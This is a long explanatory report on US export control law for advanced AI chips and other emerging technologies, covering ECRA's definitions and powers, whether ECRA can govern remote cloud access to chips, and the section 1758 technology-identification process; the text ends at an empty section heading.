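# US export control law for emerging technologies and its limits over cloud computing

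## What export controls regulate, and how cloud computing differs from shipping a chip

Export controls are laws that restrict sending goods, software and technical knowledge to other countries. Governments use them mainly to keep weapons, and the means of making weapons, away from rivals. The US Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce, and Congress has delegated part of that power to the executive branch through statutes. Since 2018 the main statute for civilian technology with military uses has been the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA). The Commerce Department uses it to limit who may buy the advanced chips that companies use to build artificial intelligence (AI).

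Cloud computing complicates that effort because a company can use such chips over the internet without buying them. A Commerce Department rule restricting this practice, known as remote access, took effect on 19 November 2026. ECRA may not authorize the whole rule. The law firm WilmerHale found the statutory authority for parts of it unclear in its client alert *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

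### Agencies, items and licences

Most of the technology at issue is "dual-use". The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021) defines dual-use goods as commodities, software or technologies with both civilian and military applications. For example, a machine tool that cuts car parts may also cut missile parts. The Commerce Department licenses exports of these goods through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The State Department licenses arms exports, and the Treasury Department administers economic sanctions, which cover imports and financial dealings as well as exports. The Defense Department has no export licensing system of its own but helps review applications to the other departments.

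The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which carry out the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA). The regulations cover more than dual-use items. According to *Part 730*, their general introduction, they also cover purely civilian items and some purely military ones that do not warrant control under the State Department's rules. An "item" is a commodity, a piece of software or a technology, and "technology" means know-how, such as a chip design or the recipe for a manufacturing process.

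A licence is the government's permission for a transaction that the rules would otherwise forbid. Only a small share of exports needs one. An exporter starts with the Commerce Control List, where each entry has a five-character Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). *Classify your item*, a guide for exporters from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), explains the code. A digit from 0 to 9 marks the broad category, a letter from A to E marks the product group, and three more digits mark the particular entry. The most advanced AI chips fall under 3A090, where 3 stands for electronics and A for physical equipment. Computers and servers that contain such chips fall under 4A090, where 4 stands for computers. Anything that the regulations cover but the list does not describe is labelled EAR99 and usually needs no licence.

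Whether an export needs a licence depends on more than the item's classification number. For a listed item, a chart of countries shows whether the reason for the control applies to the destination. Under end-use and end-user controls, even an unlisted item may need a licence because of what the buyer will do with it or who the buyer is. Embargoes on countries such as Cuba cover nearly all items. Nobody may proceed with a deal knowing that a violation is about to occur.

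The licence requirement for advanced chips combines these tests. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) concerns this requirement, which dates from November 2023. The requirement applies to sales of 3A090 and 4A090 items to any company that has its headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or a "Country Group D:5" country, meaning one under a US arms embargo, such as China. It applies wherever such a buyer (a "covered company") is located, so an exporter needs a licence to sell these chips to a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Japan just as it does to sell them to the parent in Shanghai.

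The Departments of State, Defense and Energy may review licence applications alongside the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). A reviewing department has 30 days to recommend approval or denial, must give legal grounds for a denial, and loses its say if it misses the deadline. Disagreements can go through two committees to a board of cabinet secretaries, and then to the President. BIS also announces in advance how it will treat certain classes of applications. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved sales to China of the H200, a powerful chip from the American company Nvidia, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Sellers still needed a licence but had a better chance of getting one.

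The word "export" is broader in these regulations than in ordinary speech. It includes sending non-public data electronically to someone abroad. It also includes releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, even in conversation, which lawyers call a deemed export. BIS reviewed 1,320 deemed export licence applications in 2019, about 4% of all the applications it received. The controls still apply to an item after it leaves the country. Shipping it from one foreign country to another is a reexport, and changing its end user or end use within one foreign country is an in-country transfer. The rules also cover some foreign-made products, either because they contain enough controlled American content or because their makers used certain American technology, software or plant.

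All of these extensions depend on somebody sending, showing or handing over an item. The regulations also restrict the activities of "US persons" wherever they are, but only activities connected with nuclear explosives, missiles, chemical and biological weapons, and certain military-intelligence users.

### The statutes before 2018

Much of this system took shape in the Cold War. Congress had let the President control exports of military equipment in 1940 and of civilian goods in 1942. After the war, with factories and farms in Europe and East Asia in ruins, Congress extended that power because it feared that foreign demand for American goods would drive up prices at home. Rivalry with the Soviet Union soon became a stronger motive. The purposes of the Export Control Act of 1949 were to protect the domestic economy, further foreign policy and guard national security. Congress meant the Act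 to lapse in 1951, but after the Korean War began, it kept renewing the Act with few changes for almost twenty years.

By the late 1960s American firms were complaining that European and Japanese competitors could sell goods that they could not. Congress replaced the near-embargo of 1949 with the Export Administration Act of 1969, which required the government to explain to Congress any restriction on goods that buyers could get elsewhere. The Export Administration Act of 1979 loosened the system further and became the foundation of today's regulations. End-use and end-user controls became more important around the end of the Cold War, when the first Bush administration turned the system towards stopping the spread of chemical and biological weapons and missiles. A list of sensitive goods was poorly suited to this because weapons programmes can also use ordinary equipment.

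Like the earlier statutes, the 1979 Act had an expiry date, and Congress repeatedly failed to renew it in time. Presidents filled the gaps with emergency powers. Gerald Ford had set the pattern in 1976, when the 1969 Act lapsed and he used the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917 to keep the controls in force. Later presidents used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), which lets a president regulate foreign transactions after declaring a national emergency. The Congressional Research Service found that the export control system rested on IEEPA from 1994 to 2018, except for ten months in 2000 and 2001.

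ECRA ended that arrangement in August 2018. It repealed the 1979 Act and, unlike its predecessors, has no expiry date. The regulations carried over, including some of their old text. As late as July 2025, the introduction published by the Bureau of Industry and Security still named the 1979 Act as the law that the EAR primarily implement and described the use of IEEPA whenever that Act lapsed.

### Data centres and the kinds of cloud service

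The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* defines a data centre as a building that houses and runs large computer systems (servers, storage and the network equipment that connects them). An ordinary data centre, which might hold a company's email and customer records, runs on general-purpose processors that work through tasks largely in sequence. An AI data centre differs in its workload, hardware and demand for power, according to the agency's *Data Centers and Cloud Computing*. It depends on graphics processing units (GPUs), which perform many calculations at once, and on high-bandwidth memory, which feeds them data fast enough to keep them busy.

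A single chip is of little use for the largest AI models, so developers link tens of thousands of them to work on the same problem, and data centers have grown to match. According to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a guide from the research group Epoch AI, which tracks computing power, OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, will need as much electricity as the population of Seattle and will cost $32 billion. Few companies can pay for such a site. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a paper on the regulation of computing providers, cites the large upfront cost of construction as the main reason AI developers often get their computing power from other companies.

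A company can get access to an AI chip in three main ways, and export control law was built around only one of them, buying the chip. The buyer holds a physical object that it can install where it likes, resell, take apart or carry across a border, and the seller has little control over what happens next.

A company can also rent computing power instead of buying chips. *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011), which the Commerce Department's standards institute published seven years before Congress passed ECRA, provides the standard vocabulary. It defines cloud computing as on-demand network access to a shared pool of computing resources. In the most basic form, infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the provider supplies processing, storage and networks, and the customer can run any software on them, including its own operating system. The provider still manages and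 controls the underlying machines and can meter their use. It can also end the customer's access by closing the account, which a chip seller cannot do after delivery.

The remaining option is software as a service (SaaS), in which the provider runs a finished application and the customer only uses it, often through a web browser. With an AI chatbot, for example, the provider has already chosen and trained the model, and the customer asks questions and gets answers. Mell and Grance placed a further category between the two, platform as a service, in which the customer brings its own applications and the provider manages the operating system and servers.

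The difference between IaaS and SaaS matters a great deal for export controls because a customer who rents enough raw computing power gets the means to build a rival model, while a chatbot account only lets its holder use an existing one.

### How a renter trains a model without a chip

An AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, and training is how those numbers are set. The developer writes a program that runs the model on a batch of examples, measures how wrong its predictions are, and shifts each weight slightly to reduce the error. The program repeats this an enormous number of times. The developer needs the chips only to carry out the arithmetic.

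A developer does not need to be near the hardware to train a model. It reserves servers under an IaaS contract, sends its program and data over the network, and starts the training run, which its engineers can monitor from another continent. When the run ends, the developer can copy the weights elsewhere or leave them on the rented servers and run the model there. The provider keeps the chips and can rent the same servers to another customer the next day.

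Cloud partners own virtually all of the computing capacity used by OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading American AI developers, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had access to computing power equal to about 1.7 million Nvidia H100s, a common yardstick for AI chips, with a plausible range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. Anthropic's arrangement with Amazon shows how much control a renter can have. In *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude*, Albergotti (2025) reported for the news site Semafor that Anthropic's model Claude was running on a million of Amazon's own chips across sites in three states. Most of the chips answered users' requests, but in the evenings Anthropic used some of them for training, pausing those runs when demand rose again during the day.

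Anthropic has promised to spend at least $114.5 billion with Google by 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by 2036, according to the Hindustan Times' report on its stock market filing, *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. It must pay whether or not it uses the capacity, and it will not own the chips it rents.

Figures on who owns the world's chips give an incomplete picture of who can train a model. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own over 70% of the world's AI computing power. All of them but Meta rent part of it out. Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, but that estimate excludes smuggled chips and any computing power they rent in data centres abroad. Their low share is some evidence that controls on sales have had an effect, but it doesn't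 show how much computing power Chinese developers can use.

If a Chinese developer wants to train a model in Japan and its Japanese subsidiary orders the chips, the exporter needs a licence because the subsidiary is a covered company. Before the November 2026 rule, a Japanese firm with no Chinese parent could buy the same chips for its own data centre and rent them to the developer, generally without needing a licence for the rental. The developer could run the same program on the same hardware in the same city, but the Japanese firm owned the chips, and BIS had long advised that a provider of computing power is "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user".

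The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) lets the government control the export, reexport and in-country transfer of items, but a customer who rents computing power does not take possession of the chips. The legal question is whether the Act still allows the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to require a licence before the chips' owner rents computing power to a company that would need a licence to buy the chips.

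## What the Export Control Reform Act authorises

The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) became law on 13 August 2018 as part of a defence authorisation act. It now makes up the *Export Control Reform* chapter of the U.S. Code, the official compilation of federal statutes, starting at section 4801 of title 50. Lawyers also use the Act's original section numbers, under which section 4812 of the Code is section 1753, and section 4817, which sets up the process for emerging and foundational technologies, is section 1758. The first part of the chapter contains the export control powers, and later parts deal with foreign boycotts and the appointment of senior officials.

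### Items, exports and transfers

Congress defined an "item" as "a commodity, software, or technology", and "technology" includes "information, in tangible or intangible form, necessary for the development, production, or use" of an item. An AI chip is a commodity, and a program that runs on it is software. The definition does not include services, and "service" is not one of the fourteen terms Congress defined at the start of the chapter. An engineer who repairs a machine or runs a calculation for a customer may hand over items in the process, but the work itself is not an item.

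An "export" includes "the shipment or transmission of the item out of the United States", in any manner. It also includes "the release or transfer of technology or source code" to a foreign person inside the United States, the deemed export described earlier. Deemed exports involve only technology and source code, so a finished chip sold to a foreign visitor in California is not exported until it leaves the country.

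The definition of "reexport" likewise covers both shipments between foreign countries and releases of technology or source code to foreign persons abroad.

An "in-country transfer" is "a change in the end-use or end user of the item" within one foreign country, even if the item does not move. For example, if a Japanese company buys a server to forecast the weather and later uses it to design missiles, the server's end use has changed. The Act does not define "end use" or "end user", which matters for cloud computing because somebody who rents time on a server might count as its end user. A change of user inside the United States is not an in-country transfer.

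In these definitions, Congress wrote that "export" and "reexport" *include* the listed events, but that "item" and "in-country transfer" *mean* what follows. Courts usually read "includes" as introducing examples and "means" as introducing a complete definition. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) therefore has more room to treat a new kind of event as an export than to treat a new kind of thing as an item. Even if "export" is read broadly, though, what is exported must be a commodity, software or technology.

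### Who is a US person

In export control law, "United States person" covers citizens, permanent residents and certain refugees, wherever they are. It also covers companies organised under American law and anyone in the United States. "Foreign person" includes any individual who is not a citizen, permanent resident or protected refugee. The definitions overlap, so an Indian engineer on a temporary work visa in Texas is both. The government may restrict the engineer's own activities as a US person, and an employer may need a licence to show the engineer a controlled design because the engineer is also a foreign person.

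A company that an American firm sets up under foreign law is not a US person under this definition. For the part of the chapter on foreign boycotts, "United States person" does include a foreign subsidiary that its American parent controls in fact. Both definitions are in the same subsection, so the omission from the export control version seems deliberate. The regulations do count an American company's foreign branches, which are legally part of the company. An American cloud provider that runs a data centre in Ireland through a branch is therefore acting as a US person there. If it uses an Irish subsidiary instead, the subsidiary is not a US person, but any Americans on its staff are.

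### The power over items

Section 4812 of the U.S. Code, *Authority of the President*, contains the Act's two main grants of power, one over items and one over activities. The President "shall control" both, so some regulation is mandatory, but the section leaves the extent of that regulation largely to the executive branch.

The power over items covers exports, reexports and in-country transfers, by US or foreign persons, of anything "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States". Congress did not explain when an item is subject to US jurisdiction. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), BIS generally equates the phrase with "subject to the EAR", the test in its own regulations, which covers everything located in the United States, US-made items anywhere, and the foreign-made products described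 earlier.

Controls under the Act apply to an item wherever it goes, so a Malaysian company with no American owners or staff can break US law by sending an American chip to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can control any kind of item, including chips, chemicals and handcuffs, provided the control serves the policies that Congress listed elsewhere in the Act.

Congress added that the President must impose these controls "without regard to the nature of the underlying transaction", and its examples include purchase orders, arrangements between companies in the same group, and joint ventures. This prevents a company from escaping a licence requirement by calling a shipment a loan or a contribution to a joint venture. If a Chinese company leases a server and the owner delivers it to Shanghai, the lease does not remove any licence requirement. But the provision covers only controls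 over "the export, reexport, or in-country transfer of items", so there must still be a shipment, a release of technology or a change of end use or end user. It does not let BIS control a rental that involves none of these.

Section 4812 also requires the President, "in exercising authority under this subchapter", to protect American advances by prohibiting "unauthorized technology transfers to foreign persons". The Act does not define a technology transfer, and the phrase sounds wider than the terms it does define. But the words "in exercising authority" suggest that Congress was directing the use of powers it had already granted.

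### The power over activities

The power over activities applies to US persons anywhere in the world, even if they never handle an American item. An American engineer who helps a foreign government build a missile entirely from foreign parts needs a licence.

Congress limited this power to six subjects: nuclear explosives; missiles; chemical or biological weapons; complete plants for making the ingredients of chemical weapons; maritime nuclear projects abroad; and the military, security or intelligence services of foreign countries. The statute does not introduce the list with "such as" or "including", and the list does not mention semiconductors, computing or AI.

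Most of the list is older than the Act. In 1991 BIS began restricting what US persons could do for foreign nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons programmes, and an executive order of November 1994 directed it to continue. ECRA gave these controls a permanent basis and added maritime nuclear projects and "foreign military intelligence services". The law firm Akin Gump's *BIS Has New Authorities to Impose Controls over Activities of US Persons* (2023) reports that the bill that became ECRA originally referred simply to "intelligence services". The word "military" was added before the bill passed, and the firm found no explanation for the change.

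Because the Act originally mentioned only military intelligence services, the President could stop Americans from working for the intelligence branch of a foreign army, but not for a civilian spy agency or a secret police force. In 2019 Reuters reported that the United Arab Emirates had hired more than a dozen former American intelligence operatives, who hacked dissidents, journalists and Americans. After four failed attempts, members of Congress got a correction into a defence bill in December 2022.

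Congress corrected the provision by changing "foreign military intelligence services" to "foreign military, security, or intelligence services". Because "military" no longer modifies "intelligence", the power now covers work for foreign armed forces in general, as well as for police and civilian intelligence services. The amendment's sponsors, Representative Tom Malinowski and Senator Ron Wyden, called it "the largest expansion of presidential export control authority in several years".

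In July 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a rule setting out how it would use the wider power, *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls*. US persons would need a licence to support the armed forces or intelligence agencies of certain countries, or the production of military equipment there. BIS planned to cover security services and the maritime nuclear projects that Congress had listed in 2018 in a separate rule.

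"Support" in these regulations includes performing "any contract, service, or employment" that a US person knows may assist or benefit a listed programme or organisation. Akin Gump calls it a "common misunderstanding" that BIS controls only commodities, software and technology. BIS can also control services themselves, including finance and negotiations, when they involve US persons and the subjects on the list.

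BIS has also applied this power to industries outside the list by treating them as routes to a listed subject. It may notify a person that an activity needs a licence, even if that person knows of no link to weapons or intelligence. It had previously done this through confidential letters to individual companies, but in October 2022 it issued a regulation notifying all US persons that they would need a licence to support the development or production of advanced-node semiconductors (chips made with the most modern processes) in China. BIS reasoned that the Chinese government and Chinese companies could use such chips for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, and that Americans would often be unable to tell when this was happening. On that reasoning, the power can reach an ordinary commercial industry, but BIS must still connect the industry to a listed subject, and it can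 bind only US persons.

### The Secretary's powers and the general clause

The President acts mainly through the Secretary of Commerce, who must consult the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy in carrying out the duties listed in section 4813 of the U.S. Code. The section's sixteen numbered paragraphs set out the parts of a licensing system, such as a list of controlled items and a list of foreign persons and end uses that threaten national security. The Secretary can attach conditions to licences, create exceptions, seize goods, and demand information from both US and foreign persons.

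Most of these paragraphs concern controlled items or their export, reexport and transfer, but the last more broadly directs the Secretary to "undertake any other action as is necessary to carry out this subchapter", as long as no other law prohibits it.

How much such a clause adds is disputed. On a broad reading, BIS can control any activity if the control is necessary for the Act's purposes. Akin Gump gives this reading some support in a footnote, which suggests that BIS arguably could have used the clause to restrict work for civilian intelligence agencies before Congress amended the list. It adds that, for unknown reasons, BIS did not use the clause when it wrote its military intelligence rule in January 2021.

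On a narrower reading, the clause helps the Secretary carry out powers found elsewhere in the Act. It would cover record-keeping, reports from exporters or conditions that stop a buyer from diverting a chip, but not a new subject of control. This reading seems better because, if the clause allowed the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to regulate any activity that bears on national security, the six-subject list would limit nothing, and Congress would have had little reason to amend it in 2022. BIS's description of the amendment also supports the narrower reading. It said the amendment was "providing" the authority to control work for foreign military, security and intelligence services, and called that authority "new". This evidence isn't conclusive, because Congress sometimes amends a statute to remove doubt and an agency may prefer to rely on the clearest authority it has.

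Section 4813 is one of the few places where the Act mentions services. Under the heading "Enhanced controls", Congress required US persons to get a licence for activities that may support the development, production or use of nuclear explosives, missiles and the other weapons-related subjects, or for "the performance of services relating to" them. BIS must refuse a licence if the activity would make a material contribution to one of them. In 2022 Congress added foreign military, security and intelligence services to section 4812 but not to this list, which therefore has five subjects instead of six. BIS read the licensing duty as covering all six in its 2024 proposal. The mismatch may matter little in practice, because section 4812 requires the President to regulate every activity on its list.

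Congress also wrote limits into section 4813. BIS cannot use the Act to restrict most exports that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) protects from presidential control, such as books and films. When the State Department has found that a government repeatedly supports terrorism, exports that could significantly help its armed forces or its ability to support terrorism need a licence, and Congress must receive at least 30 days' notice before BIS grants one.

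### The policies that guide licensing

Congress listed the purposes of export controls in section 4811 of title 50 of the U.S. Code. The government may use controls "only after full consideration of the impact on the economy", and only as far as necessary to protect national security, advance foreign policy or meet international obligations. The listed purposes include preventing the spread of weapons, preserving American military superiority, protecting human rights abroad and making it easier for NATO allies to fight together. Keeping scarce goods at home, one aim of the 1949 Act, is not on the list.

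Some of these aims conflict. Military superiority may call for a ban on selling advanced chips to a rival. Under another paragraph of the Act, national security also depends on American leadership in science and manufacturing, which requires American firms to be competitive in world markets, and the government must keep checking whether its controls are harming them. A ban that protects a military lead in the short term could reduce the revenue that chip companies spend on research. Congress did not rank the aims, but it allowed the government to use its authority only in furtherance of "all of the objectives".

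Section 4811 also describes controls that several governments share as the most effective. It calls for limits on controls that the United States imposes alone, which generally work less well when buyers can get the same items elsewhere.

Two other passages in the statement of policy could help an agency that wants to act against a new threat. Under the first, export controls must have "the flexibility to be adapted to address new threats in the future". Under the second, the President should regulate the release of critical technologies to foreign persons "regardless of the nature of the underlying transaction". But a statement of policy usually guides how powers are used rather than creating them, and Congress put the powers themselves in the sections that follow.

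Crowell & Moring's *President Trump Signs Amendment to Export Control Reform Act* (2025) describes a law of August 2025 that requires BIS to report to Congress each year on certain licence applications and enforcement actions. The report covers exports to organisations in arms-embargoed countries that are on BIS's Entity List or Military End-User List, which name foreign parties subject to special licence requirements. The law, which passed the Senate unanimously, did not change the Act's definitions or the powers it grants.

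### Penalties and enforcement

*Penalties*, section 4819 of the U.S. Code, makes it unlawful to violate the Act, the regulations or a licence, or to attempt, solicit or assist a violation. Anyone who does so wilfully commits a crime and can be fined up to $1 million, and individuals can also be imprisoned for up to 20 years. After a conviction, the court must order the offender to forfeit property used in the violation or gained from it. The Secretary can also bar the offender from exporting for up to ten years and extend the bar to related companies.

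The Secretary may impose a civil fine for each violation, wilful or not, of up to $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For a large sale of AI servers, twice the transaction value would be far more than $300,000. The Secretary can also revoke a company's licences or prohibit it from exporting controlled items, which may harm an international manufacturer more than the fine.

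One of the offences covers services, and it applies to foreign companies as well as American ones. Nobody may buy, store, use, sell, loan, finance "or otherwise service" an item subject to the regulations while knowing that a violation has occurred, or is about to occur, in connection with it. A technician who maintains a server knowing it was smuggled into the country commits this offence. The provision applies only where there is such a violation, so it does not prohibit maintaining a lawfully exported server.

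The U.S. Code's *Enforcement*, section 4820, gives the Secretary police-like powers for investigations. Commerce Department agents can issue subpoenas, carry firearms, make arrests, seize goods and run undercover operations, including through companies set up for the purpose. They can also investigate and check on shipments abroad, as far as the applicable law allows. The Secretary should ordinarily treat a company's effective compliance programme as a reason for a lower civil penalty.

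### Rules without notice and comment

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 generally requires most federal agencies to publish proposed rules, accept public comments and explain their final decisions. It also allows people harmed by a rule to ask a court to set it aside. Section 4821 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts ECRA from nearly all of that law, including its sections on rulemaking, formal hearings and judicial review. The exemption from judicial review restricts the usual kind of lawsuit against a rule.

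BIS can therefore issue a binding rule without warning, which helps stop buyers from stockpiling goods before a ban starts. It can still choose to ask for comments, and it allowed about two months for them on its July 2024 proposal.

The exemption has limits. Before imposing a civil penalty, the Secretary must give the accused notice and an opportunity for a formal hearing under the ordinary procedures. The President must also notify a Senate committee and a House committee in advance of any proposed change to the regulations and explain its purpose. The Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records, still applies, but BIS must withhold licence applications and related information unless the Secretary decides that releasing them is in the national interest.

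### The contrast with "defense services"

Arms export law includes a general power over services. The State Department licenses weapons exports under the Arms Export Control Act. Section 2778 of title 22 of the U.S. Code authorises the President to control "defense articles and defense services" and to decide what belongs in each category. The designated articles and services make up the United States Munitions List. Congress set no separate test for commercial exports. For those exports, section 2794 defines both terms as whatever the President has designated.

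The State Department's definition in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Defense service* entry covers giving foreign persons assistance, including training, with the design, manufacture, repair, operation or use of a defense article. It also covers military training of foreign forces, even by correspondence course. An American mechanic who teaches a foreign air force to maintain its fighter jets needs authorisation even without transferring any parts or documents. Arms brokers also need a licence, and brokering includes financing or transporting someone else's weapons shipment.

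ECRA has no equivalent for civilian or dual-use technology, and it covers services through special cases. If an American consultant helps a foreign bank run its computers more efficiently without handing over controlled software or technology, ECRA does not generally require a licence. It can require one if the client is a foreign intelligence service that BIS's rules cover, or if the consultant knows that the computers reached the bank illegally.

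The contrast is limited evidence, because Congress wrote the two statutes decades apart and for different departments. ECRA's own wording is stronger evidence. Congress mentioned services when it wanted to cover them, as in the rules on weapons programmes and on items involved in a violation. In the offence of making false statements to the government, it referred both to the export, reexport or transfer of an item and to "a service or other activity of a United States person described in section 4813". But it left services out of the definition of an item and the power over items.

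The difference affects how each department can respond to a new concern. In July 2024, on the same day that BIS published its proposal on US persons, the State Department (2024) proposed to widen its definition of defense services. The new definition would cover some intelligence and military assistance that involves no defense article, on the ground that such help can give a foreign government a critical advantage. The State Department could propose this under its existing power to designate defense services, while BIS based its proposal on words that Congress had added to ECRA in December 2022. By June 2026 the State Department's definition in the Code of Federal Regulations had not changed.

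## The process for emerging and foundational technologies

The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) gives the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) a general power to control items, and section 1758 also requires the government to search for important technologies that existing controls have missed. The section came out of a wider effort to change how the United States reviews foreign investment, according to Akin Gump's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* (2018). Rafaelof's *Unfinished Business* (2021), a staff report for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, explains that Chinese efforts to acquire sensitive American technology prompted Congress to tighten both export controls and foreign investment review in the same defence bill.

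Section 1758 covers "emerging and foundational technologies", but Congress defined neither term. Officials have generally used "emerging" for technologies still in development and "foundational" for mature ones already in production.

### The steps in section 1758

The President must lead a regular process, with the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State Departments, to identify technologies that are "essential to the national security of the United States". A technology doesn't qualify if it already belongs to one of five older categories of "critical technologies" in the foreign investment statute. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explains in *Identification and Review of Controls for Certain Foundational Technologies* (2020) that the remaining technologies are mainly EAR99 items, which the control list does not describe, and items that BIS controls only for a few reasons, such as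 anti-terrorism or crime control. American companies can usually export these items without a licence, even to China.

The agencies must draw on public and classified information, reviews of foreign investments, and advice from a committee of outside experts. They must then consider three things:

- how far foreign countries have developed the technology;
- how export controls might affect its development in the United States;
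- how well controls would limit its spread abroad.

The process must also include a period for public comment, although Congress otherwise exempted BIS's rulemaking under ECRA from the usual duty to consult the public.

Once the agencies have identified a technology, the Commerce Department must establish "appropriate controls" on its export, reexport and in-country transfer. It can start with interim measures, such as telling a particular company that it needs a licence. The department has wide discretion over how strict the controls are, but it must at least require a licence for exports to countries under a US embargo, including an arms embargo. China is under a US arms embargo, so exporting any identified technology there requires a licence unless an exception applies.

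Congress listed five kinds of transaction for which the department need not require a licence. One is the sale of a finished product and its accompanying technology, if the seller generally offers both to its customers. Another is a contribution to an industry standard. If a joint venture applies for a licence, the department may also require it to name its significant foreign owners. These provisions suggest that Congress worried less about ordinary sales than about partnerships that pass on know-how.

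The State Department must then propose the technology to the relevant multilateral regime, a group of supplier countries that agree on common control lists. The United States belongs to four: the Wassenaar Arrangement for conventional arms and dual-use goods, the Australia Group for chemical and biological weapons, the Missile Technology Control Regime, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group. If the regime has not added the technology after three years, the control does not lapse automatically, but the responsible American agency may decide whether national security justifies keeping it without the regime's agreement.

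Identifying a technology under section 1758 also affects investment, because the technology automatically becomes a critical technology for the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS). The committee, which the Treasury Department leads, reviews foreign purchases of American businesses for security risks. Suppose a start-up develops a new kind of sensor that no control list describes. It can generally sell the sensor to a Chinese company without a licence, and a Chinese fund may be able to buy a stake in the start-up without notifying CFIUS. If the agencies identify the sensor under section 1758, the sale will ordinarily need a licence and the investment may require a filing with CFIUS.

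### The notices of 2018 and 2020

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began by publishing *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* on 19 November 2018. The notice listed fourteen broad categories that might contain emerging technologies, including biotechnology, quantum computing, robotics and hypersonics. BIS gave the public thirty days to comment on how to define such technologies and how controls would affect American leadership, and Rafaelof counted 246 responses. BIS also said that it did not want to extend its jurisdiction to "fundamental research", which the regulations do not cover.

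The AI category had eleven examples, including "AI chipsets" and "AI cloud technologies". BIS did not explain the second phrase. Under section 1758, it could have controlled exports of the software or know-how behind a cloud service, but listing the technology would not have restricted renting out computing power.

BIS did not ask about foundational technologies until 27 August 2020. It suggested looking at items that already needed a licence for military users in certain countries, rather than listing categories as it had before. Its examples were chipmaking equipment and the associated software, lasers, sensors and underwater systems, which it linked to military innovation in China, Russia and Venezuela. It also said that "foundational technologies" included commodities and software as well as know-how, the regulations' narrower meaning of "technology". A process limited to know-how could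 not have covered a chipmaking machine. The Act defines "technology" in open-ended terms, which leaves some room for this broader reading.

### The first 37 controls

By September 2021, BIS had used the process to identify 37 emerging technologies but no foundational ones, according to its acting head's testimony to the Commission, *Prepared Statement of Jeremy Pelter* (Pelter, 2021). BIS had added the 37 to the Commerce Control List through four final rules, dated 23 May 2019, 6 January 2020, 17 June 2020 and 5 October 2020.

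Multilateral regimes had also adopted controls on 36 of the 37. The exception was probably software that uses neural networks to automate the analysis of geospatial imagery, which BIS controlled in January 2020. BIS placed the software in a temporary class, created in 2012 for items that the control list does not yet describe, and renewed the classification a year later. It was unclear at the time whether this control came from section 1758. Rafaelof wrote that BIS had never said that it did, but the date of the rule is among the four that Pelter gave.

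The number 37 overstates how productive the new process was. The June 2020 rule alone covered 24 items related to chemical and biological weapons, and BIS issued it to implement Australia Group decisions. Those items did not seem to come from the fourteen categories of 2018. BIS had been adding technologies agreed in the regimes to its list for years, and it would probably have added many of these without section 1758. Pelter presented the section as a continuation of earlier practice. Four months before ECRA passed, for example, BIS had worked with the Nuclear Suppliers Group and then moved certain components for producing tritium, a material used in nuclear weapons, from temporary US controls to permanent ones.

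### Marine toxins, from proposal to licence

On 23 May 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed in *Commerce Control List* (2022) to control the toxins brevetoxin, gonyautoxin, nodularin and palytoxin, which occur naturally in organisms such as algae, bacteria and corals. Gonyautoxins cause paralytic shellfish poisoning, which can be fatal, and nodularins may cause irreversible liver damage. The interagency process had identified the synthesis and collection of these toxins because new methods made them easier to isolate and purify, and therefore to use in biological weapons. BIS already controlled close relatives of two of them.

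BIS proposed to add the four toxins to ECCN 1C351, an existing entry on the control list. A separate entry covers technology for developing or producing items listed in 1C351, so it would cover methods for making the toxins without amendment. The toxins were not on any Australia Group list, and BIS noted that its controls would be unilateral unless the group adopted similar ones.

BIS took public comments until 22 June, asking whether the proposed controls were clear and what capacity the United States and other countries had to make the toxins. On 17 January 2023, less than eight months after the proposal, it published the final controls in *Implementation of Australia Group Decisions From 2021 and 2022 Virtual Meetings* (2023). An American laboratory or company now needs a licence to send palytoxin, or a controlled method of producing it, to a university in China.

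The toxins also led BIS to stop distinguishing between emerging and foundational technologies. The toxins were not new and might count as foundational, but the methods of synthesising them could count as emerging. Likewise, one company might already be using a technology in production while its competitors were still developing it. Some commenters had asked for precise criteria for "foundational", but BIS thought their suggestions did not meaningfully separate the two classes. It admitted that sorting technologies into these classes had sometimes delayed controls.

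The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has since called both emerging and foundational technologies "Section 1758 technologies". It explained in an announcement that there were "no legal differences between the two terms". This seems right, because Congress attached the same controls, reports and effect on investment reviews to both.

### Later uses of the section

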